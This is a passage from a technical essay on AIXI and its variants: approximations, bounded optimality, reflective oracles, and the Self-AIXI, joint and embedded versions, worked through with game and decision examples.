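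Hutter hoped in 2012 that a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW might learn hundreds of arcade games by trial and error, which he said would be sensational. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind reported that one algorithm had learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. The team included Veness, Legg and David Silver, another of MC-AIXI-CTW's designers. Their algorithm trained a neural network to estimate the value of each action directly. It was not a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW, since it used no mixture of possible environments and did not search through imagined futures.

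Whether this success counts for or against the approximation claim depends on what "closer to AIXI" means. If it means closer in construction, the success counts against the claim, because the Atari program was further from AIXI than MC-AIXI-CTW and still far more capable at arcade games. If it means closer in the reward an agent collects, the program did come closer, but so does every agent that improves, which makes the claim true by definition. Hutter leans toward the second reading in his 2012 overview, where he suggests regarding existing approaches to AI as effective approximations of his theory. That may help researchers see how the approaches are related, but it gives no reason to expect an agent modeled on AIXI to do better than one that isn't.

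Hutter's recent co-authors are fairly modest about practical progress. Genewein and colleagues write that some algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily. They say that practical algorithms that scale are still "elusive", and that this theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), a paper on agents whose computation is part of their environment, still lists practical approximations as a key area of interest.

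Genewein and colleagues also see a closer connection to current AI. Developers train large language models to predict enormous amounts of text, and a model that predicts text well can also compress it well, so one can regard this training as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor that improves with scale. Following AIXI's definition would then mean adding explicit planning. They cite work showing that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, and they treat it as an open question how far today's agents fit the description. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

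If they are right, AIXI can help explain why a method works after other people have found it. That would be useful, but the approximation claim is stronger. The argument is also much more about prediction than action, and AIXI's guarantees have always been strongest for prediction.

### A standard that counts the cost of thinking

Hutter's statement that nobody has a satisfactory theory of intelligence under limited resources came 25 years after one well-known attempt. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed ranking programs instead of policies. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would get a higher expected reward on the same machine in the same environment. In symbols:

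```
best program for machine M  =  argmax  V(p, M, μ)
                                 p
```

Here p ranges over the programs that M can run, and V is the expected reward when M runs p in an environment that keeps changing while M computes.

Russell and Subramanian also use a mail sorter as an example. For the sorter on the belt, their standard correctly ranks the program that answers in a second above the one that takes an hour. Under this standard, an imperfect program can also be the best choice. Suppose the only programs available are the perfect one that takes an hour and a rule of thumb that takes a second and sorts 80% of letters correctly. The rule of thumb scores 80 per hundred letters and the perfect program scores 0. On a machine 3,600 times faster, the perfect program answers in a second and scores 100, so it becomes the better choice.

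A defender of AIXI has several replies. Bounded optimality defines the best program but gives no method for finding it, and the search may be extremely hard. Russell and Subramanian often settle for a looser standard, under which a program only has to match the best one when it runs on a machine faster by some constant factor. The best program also changes with the machine, so there is no single ideal agent. Finally, bounded optimality needs an environment, or a set of weighted environments, to score programs on, and Hutter's theory offers such weights.

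The first reply applies to AIXI too, since its equation gives no method for computing its choices. The second is correct, but AIXI already varies with its reference machine, and a real designer usually knows which computer the agent will run on. The third suggests that the two standards can be combined. A designer could look for the program that earns the most reward on a given machine, averaged over environments with Hutter's weights. AIXI's score would then be an upper bound, and the highest-scoring program might not resemble AIXI.

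Bounded optimality doesn't solve the anvil puzzle, though, because Russell and Subramanian let the environment change while the program runs but keep the machine outside that environment. Other researchers have tried to account for more of the resources that thinking uses. Genewein and colleagues mention thermodynamic bounded rationality, which borrows a formula from physics to define the best decision for an agent that uses up resources when it processes information.

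### Are the remaining problems only computational?

Limited computing power seems to be the only obstacle consistent with the reduction claim. A slow mail sorter, for example, seems to have a purely computational problem, since an infinitely fast computer would solve it.

Hutter described one way a machine might work on this problem by itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine spends part of its time on a task and the rest looking for a better program. It switches only when it has proved that the new program does the same job faster. Such a machine could start with AIXItl, which needs far more resources than anyone will ever have, and in theory improve it step by step. Hutter doubted that anyone could prove it would get much faster. Even if it did, each new program would have to meet AIXItl's original specification, so anything that specification leaves out would still be missing.

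Building MC-AIXI-CTW required deciding which hypotheses to keep, how far ahead to plan and how often to act at random. These are decisions about how to use limited computing power, and AIXI's equation doesn't settle them because it has no term for the computing power a calculation uses. To settle them, somebody first has to say what it means to use limited computing power well.

Hutter proposed AIXI because he thought computing power couldn't replace a definition of intelligence. He also says that nobody has a satisfactory definition that includes limited resources, and every real agent will have limited resources. By his own argument, then, at least one remaining problem is conceptual.

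## Versions of AIXI that are part of the world they model

AIXI's position outside its world is another conceptual problem that more computing power would not solve. Researchers on both sides of the dispute have tried to solve it by changing AIXI's definition. Two critics of AIXI, Soares and Christiano, helped develop the mathematical device that most of these attempts use, and Hutter has since co-written two papers that build on it.

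The versions differ mainly in what one hypothesis describes and in how the agent treats its own actions:

| Version | What a hypothesis describes | The agent's own actions |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | An environment | Free choices, which the environment takes as input |
| Space-time embedded intelligence | A whole world, with the agent's code in it | Events in that world |
| Reflective AIXI | An environment, which may contain other reflective AIXIs | Free choices |
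| Self-AIXI | Either an environment or a policy | The agent predicts them from its past actions |
| Joint AIXI | A source of both actions and percepts | The agent predicts them together with its percepts |
| Embedded AIXI | The same, but the source may contain embedded AIXIs | The agent predicts them together with its percepts |

### The agent as bits on a tape

Orseau and Ring, who invented the delusion box, went furthest. In 2012 they proposed several degrees of "space-time embedded intelligence." In the most extreme version, the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. The world's own rules run the agent, rather than a second machine, and they can alter or erase its bits like any others, so the model can represent an anvil destroying the agent.

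Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. AIXI's equation gives an action for every history, whereas a theory in which the agent may be any string of bits implies very little until someone specifies the world. Wyeth made a similar point when he said that the best thing to build before a flood might be a boat. A critic could answer that builders actually face this problem, and that leaving it hard doesn't make a theory wrong.

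Wyeth and Hutter also set aside some approaches that depart further from AIXI. One is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021 as a theory of induction for agents inside the physical world.

### Why AIXI can't simply join its own list

The other repairs start from AIXI's absence from its own hypothesis class. The obvious fix is to add it, but this doesn't work.

Suppose two agents each keep a list of policies that the other might follow. Agent 1's best policy isn't on agent 2's list, so we add it. This changes agent 2's beliefs, and its best policy may change to one that isn't on agent 1's list. Adding that policy may then change agent 1's best policy, and so on without end.

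In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who maximize their expected reward in a repeated game will learn to play almost as game theory prescribes, if each gives at least some probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. It is difficult to find a large class of policies that also contains the best policies for players who hold beliefs about that class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that finding one took 22 years.

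The agents also can't simulate each other, because agent 1 would have to simulate agent 2 simulating agent 1, and neither would ever finish. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to guess what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks, in order to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned.

### How a reflective oracle works

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano found a way around the regress in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it might not be able to compute. Their reflective oracle answers questions of this form:

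```
Is the probability that program T, given input x, outputs α greater than p?
```

T may itself query the same oracle. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer at random.

The game of matching pennies shows why it needs this freedom. Two players each show heads or tails. Matcher wins if the two coins are the same, and Mismatcher wins if they differ. Each player knows the other's program:

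- **Matcher** asks whether Mismatcher is more likely than not to show heads. It shows heads if the oracle says yes and tails if it says no.
- **Mismatcher** asks whether Matcher is more likely than not to show heads. It shows tails if the oracle says yes and heads if it says no.

Suppose Matcher shows heads more than half the time. The oracle then has to answer "yes" to Mismatcher, so Mismatcher always shows tails. This means the oracle has to answer "no" to Matcher, so Matcher always shows tails too, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming Matcher shows heads less than half the time leads to a contradiction in the same way.

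So Matcher must show heads exactly half the time. It does this only if the oracle answers its question at random, which the oracle may do only if Mismatcher also shows heads exactly half the time. Without simulating each other, both players end up, in effect, tossing a fair coin. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing its policy alone.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently, for every program at once.

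### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used this oracle in 2015 to define reflective AIXI, which considers every environment that a program with access to the oracle can produce. A program with the same access can also choose reflective AIXI's actions, so the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. It therefore considers environments that contain a second reflective AIXI.

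Ties between actions are the main obstacle to this result. As with ordinary AIXI, an agent that keeps refining its estimates may never settle on one of two equally good actions. Wyeth and colleagues explain how the oracle solves this. The agent describes to the oracle a program that outputs "left" with this probability:

```
½ × (value of left − value of right + 1)
```

If pressing left is worth 0.7 and pressing right is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half, gets the answer "yes", and presses left. If the two values are equal, the oracle may give any answer, because both buttons are equally good.

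Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published a solution to the grain of truth problem in 2016. The 2025 paper, which Wyeth and Hutter wrote with Leike and Taylor, fills gaps in that solution and proves convergence in two settings. In the first, players who maximize expected reward and know the rules of a repeated game, but not each other's policies, eventually play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In the second, the players don't know the game either, but they use Thompson sampling. The probability that each player's policy is almost a best reply to the others then approaches 1, even if the players start out unaware that anyone else exists. The second result doesn't extend to plain reward maximizers because, like AIXI, they may decide that exploring is too dangerous.

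Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, partly because some reflective oracles are limit-computable. The one serious limitation they name is that the agent still has unlimited computing power. An agent that already calculates everything perfectly has no reason to want a faster processor, so it is unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself.

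Reflective AIXI still treats its actions as free choices made from outside the world it models. Access to an oracle therefore doesn't answer Bensinger's argument from other minds. Even if the agent could predict exactly what a drug would do to another reflective AIXI, nothing in its definition lets it infer that the drug would affect it the same way.

The oracle removes one way AIXI could represent its own death. Martin and colleagues interpreted AIXI's missing probability as its chance of dying, but a reflective oracle reassigns that probability to percepts, so the total is always 1. Reflective AIXI therefore never expects its percepts to stop. It can still represent death as an endless series of percepts without reward, but only if a program on its list explicitly describes that series.

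### Self-AIXI and low expectations

AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action in every later cycle. Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2023. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has hypotheses about its own policy as well as its environment. It weights the policies by how well they predict its past actions, and uses the weighted average to predict its future ones. It picks the action that would bring the most reward if it went on to behave as predicted. Its equation keeps the first max from AIXI's and replaces every later one with an average over the agent's predicted actions.

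Wyeth and colleagues think this arguably describes human planning too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. It also resembles practical programs that train a network to imitate the results of a search that takes a lot of computation, then use the network to guide the next search.

The agent with two buttons shows what changes. It has three cycles to live and thinks there is a 20% chance that the right button pays 4. The left button always pays 1. Suppose it predicts that after trying the right button it will act on the result with probability x, and will otherwise just press left. Trying the right button first is then worth:

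```
0.8 × 2  +  0.2 × [4 + 8x + 2(1 − x)]  =  2.8 + 1.2x
```

If it presses left now, it expects to keep pressing left, for a total of 3. So it experiments only if x is above one sixth. AIXI in effect sets x to 1, which gives the value of 4.0 in the original example.

This partly answers the objection that AIXI ignores the chance that it will decide badly later. An agent that expects a drug to impair its judgment can now take that into account. But low expectations can also persist because the agent never tests them. If x starts below one sixth, the agent never tries the right button, so it never sees itself make use of an experiment.

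Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI under certain assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's list of policies includes its own. They didn't construct such a list, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using a reflective oracle. Another assumption limits how much worse the agent's predicted behavior may become after it takes an action it didn't predict. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this second assumption holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes, apart from some exotic exceptions.

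Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, proved the conjecture false in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. For a suitably chosen reference machine and a computable environment, Self-AIXI never converges to the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even though the truth is in its hypothesis class. The proof builds on the dogmatic priors that Leike and Hutter used against AIXI. Planning more than one step ahead doesn't prevent the failure if the number of steps is fixed, but an agent that plans further and further ahead as it gets older avoids it.

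Self-AIXI also keeps its hypotheses about its own policy separate from its hypotheses about the environment. It updates the first set only on its actions and the second only on its percepts. No single hypothesis can state that the same physical law governs both its policy and the environment, so Self-AIXI could learn that magnets corrupt memory chips in general without raising its estimate of the risk to its own chips.

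### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to treat its actions and percepts as one sequence, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. Joint AIXI, the variant that Wyeth and Hutter studied, does this and picks the actions after which Solomonoff's predictor gives the highest expected reward.

The two agents treat evidence differently:

```
AIXI:        new weight  ∝  old weight × probability of the percept
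joint AIXI:  new weight  ∝  old weight × probability of the action and the percept
```

So joint AIXI also lowers a program's weight for failing to predict joint AIXI's own actions. Suppose the reward always equals the action, which is 0 or 1. One program, Echo, predicts the reward perfectly from the action but gives each action a probability of 1/2. Another, Mimic, predicts every action perfectly but gives only a 3/4 probability to the reward equaling the action. In each cycle, Echo therefore gives a probability of 1/2 to the action and reward that occur, and Mimic gives 3/4. After ten cycles, joint AIXI has multiplied the odds in favor of Mimic by about 58, although only Echo is right about the environment. Ordinary AIXI ignores how well the programs predict its actions, so it multiplies the odds in favor of Echo by about 18.

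If some program can print the actions, this problem eventually goes away, because a third program can combine Echo's rule for rewards with Mimic's predictions of the actions and will beat both. Wyeth and Hutter's negative result, which rests on an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, concerns sequences of actions that no program can print. For some such sequence, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole series of correct rewards falls toward zero. This can't happen to AIXI, because the starting weight of the echo rule sets a minimum. If that weight is a thousandth of AIXI's total, for example, AIXI always gives the whole series a probability of at least a thousandth, whatever the actions are.

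This failure is surprising because a person would spot the rule almost immediately. But the proof relies on an adversary to choose the actions, while in practice Joint AIXI's own policy chooses them. That policy is also outside its hypothesis class, which makes it hard to prove anything useful about the actions it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't know whether Joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

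Their positive result, that joint AIXI can learn any deterministic environment, depends on normalizing the predictor's probabilities. If the predictor assigns 0.6 to a 0 and 0.2 to a 1, dividing each by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.75 and 0.25.

Several questions remain open:

- Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments with randomness, but they have not settled it.
- They would like to show that joint AIXI learns quickly when it picks its own actions, as AIXI does, and have no such proof.
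- They conjecture that joint AIXI sometimes predicts much better than AIXI, because its actions can be useful clues.

Normalizing guarantees learning, but it also removes the estimate of death that AIXI has without any addition to its definition, which matters for the anvil puzzle. Martin and colleagues would interpret the missing 0.2 in the example as the probability of death. Once the agent has divided that 0.2 among the symbols that might still come, it no longer expects its percepts ever to stop.

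Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise in which each hypothesis predicts both actions and percepts, but the agent judges it only by how well it predicts percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives the true percepts at least as much probability as either AIXI or joint AIXI does. They call it "rather fascinating" but do not develop it.

They conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original choice to build a separate theory of environments for studying Cartesian agents. That is a fair defense of the choice as mathematics, but it doesn't show that a physical agent doesn't need a theory of itself.

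### Embedded AIXI

Meulemans and colleagues combine joint AIXI's single list of hypotheses with an oracle. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. Because these programs can consult the oracle, the list includes universes that contain the agent, alone or with others of its kind. In such a universe, the agent's predictions about its percepts and its own actions converge to the truth, so joint AIXI's problem doesn't arise.

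This version comes closer than the others to supplying the hypothesis that Bensinger said was missing. One universe program can apply the same rule to every brain, including the agent's. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a simplicity prior favors such programs on any reference machine. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000. The prior therefore gives far more weight to a universe with two copies than to any particular universe with two unrelated agents. An embedded AIXI starts out expecting that others may work as it does, and what it learns about them is evidence about itself.

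Its own actions are evidence about them too, and this changes what it does. Take a game in which two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose the agent gives probability s to the other player being its exact copy, and otherwise expects the other to cooperate half the time. Its expected scores are:

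| Choice | If the other is a copy | If not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 1 | 1 + s |
| Defect | 1 | 2 | 2 − s |

Embedded AIXI cooperates when s is above one half. An agent that treats its action as a free choice made from outside the world always defects, because it holds the other player's action fixed, and defecting then earns an extra point whatever the other player does.

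Philosophers disagree about which of these agents is rational. Embedded AIXI follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. Meulemans and colleagues justify their choice of evidential decision theory by saying that it makes more cooperation possible and suits today's AI models, which predict actions and observations in one stream. These are reasons to find the theory useful, but they don't give someone who thinks defecting against a copy is correct any reason to accept embedded AIXI as the ideal.

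The problem of the $5 and $10 bills from *Embedded Agency* also arises in this theory. Meulemans and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by requiring that the agent never be certain what it will do, which they can arrange by including a universe in which it acts at random. This makes the calculation possible but doesn't ensure a sensible answer.

Suppose the agent is almost sure that it will take the $5. It splits the remaining probability between two universes where it picks at random. One tenth goes to a universe where the bills are genuine, and nine tenths to one where the $10 bill is a worthless fake. When the agent assumes that it takes the $10, only those two universes remain, so it values that bill at $1. It therefore takes the $5 and never gets the evidence that would correct its belief. This is the dogmatic prior again, now applied to the agent's beliefs about what would happen if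 it acted differently.

### The anvil again

Meulemans and colleagues also propose a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agent's overall prediction instead of about individual programs. Unlike a reflective oracle, it leaves missing probability as it is. They suggest assigning that probability to a special symbol meaning that the universe, including the agent, has ceased to exist. With this oracle, however, all agents have to share one prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions before it acts, so it can look only a limited number of steps ahead.

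Unlike the original AIXI, an agent of this kind can hold the hypothesis that an anvil would end its actions, but it is less clear whether it would act on that hypothesis. Suppose the robot tips the anvil over and sees it falling, and the anvil then has a 50% chance of crushing the computer before the robot can act again. If the computer survives, the robot will collect 10 more units of reward, so the expected reward from tipping the anvil over is 5 units.

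The agent values its next action by predicting which percepts would follow if it took that action. But a crushed computer takes no actions, so assuming any action rules out the universes in which the anvil hits. By the paper's definitions, the agent therefore seems to value the plan at 10. It would count the danger correctly if death came after an action and before the next percept, because the calculation would then still include the probability of death. It would also count the danger correctly beyond the steps it plans explicitly, where it relies on predictions of its own behavior, including that it may do nothing.

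If this is right, planning further ahead makes the blind spot larger, yet an embedded AIXI has to plan further and further ahead to be sure of converging to its best policy. Someone could probably repair the definition, for instance by counting the chance of having no next action as a reward of zero. But the example suggests that an agent may have the right hypothesis about its own destruction and still plan as though it were indestructible.

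### Is there still one standard?

AIXI already varies with its reference machine. The repaired versions vary with the oracle as well.

All reflective oracles must give the same answer to some questions, as in matching pennies, but can differ on others. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. Each driver asks the oracle whether the other is more likely than not to keep left, then keeps left if the answer is yes and right if it is no. The oracle can answer yes to both drivers, no to both, or at random to both, and still be consistent. If the drivers consult different oracles, one may keep left while the other keeps right, and they crash.

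The theorems about reflective AIXI assume that all the players share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real people. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind. Driving on a particular side of the road is an example of such a shared convention, but a government had to choose the side, and a theory of ideal driving gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

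A defender can say that the ideal should leave this choice open. Neither side of the road is better, so nothing would justify an ideal that picked one. Game theorists have long accepted that a game can have more than one equilibrium.

Programs that never halt are a harder case for the defender. A reflective oracle has to assign them outputs, and these can be arbitrary. One oracle could make such a program print all the winning numbers of a future lottery, and an agent using that oracle would have a short program for the lottery among its hypotheses from the start. Any probability distribution over sequences is computable with the help of some reflective oracle. The choice of oracle can therefore give an agent knowledge or prejudice, just as the choice of reference machine can.

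Wyeth and colleagues ask how central or unique reflective oracles are among the solutions to the grain of truth problem. They know that every reflective oracle supports all ordinary computable distributions, but not whether the oracles have anything else in common. Meulemans and colleagues avoid arbitrary outputs from programs that never halt, but they don't know whether their inductor is unique, even for a fixed prior.

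Nobody has shown that any of these agents is the right ideal for a physical world. Choosing among them means choosing a reference machine, an oracle and a decision theory. Hutter's equation settled only the decision theory, and it did that by treating every action as an input from outside, which the repairs are meant to change.

The critics can fairly take this work as support, since each repair makes the reduction claim look weaker. Putting AIXI inside its world required a new kind of oracle, and Hutter is writing papers about what goes wrong without one. Neither would have been needed if putting AIXI inside its world were a computational detail.

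But the repairs also count in AIXI's favor. All except Orseau and Ring's most extreme model still weight hypotheses by simplicity, update on evidence and maximize expected reward. When MIRI's researchers wanted a theory of agents that can reason about each other, they too began with AIXI and changed its hypothesis class.

These versions of AIXI do not yet amount to a theory of Emmy, the agent in *Embedded Agency* who lives inside her world. Demski and Garrabrant require an embedded agent's models to fit inside the environment they describe. An embedded AIXI meets this requirement only in a universe that provides an oracle no computer can fully reproduce. A robot in our universe would have to guess the oracle's answers, and the theorems do not establish how accurate its guesses must be.
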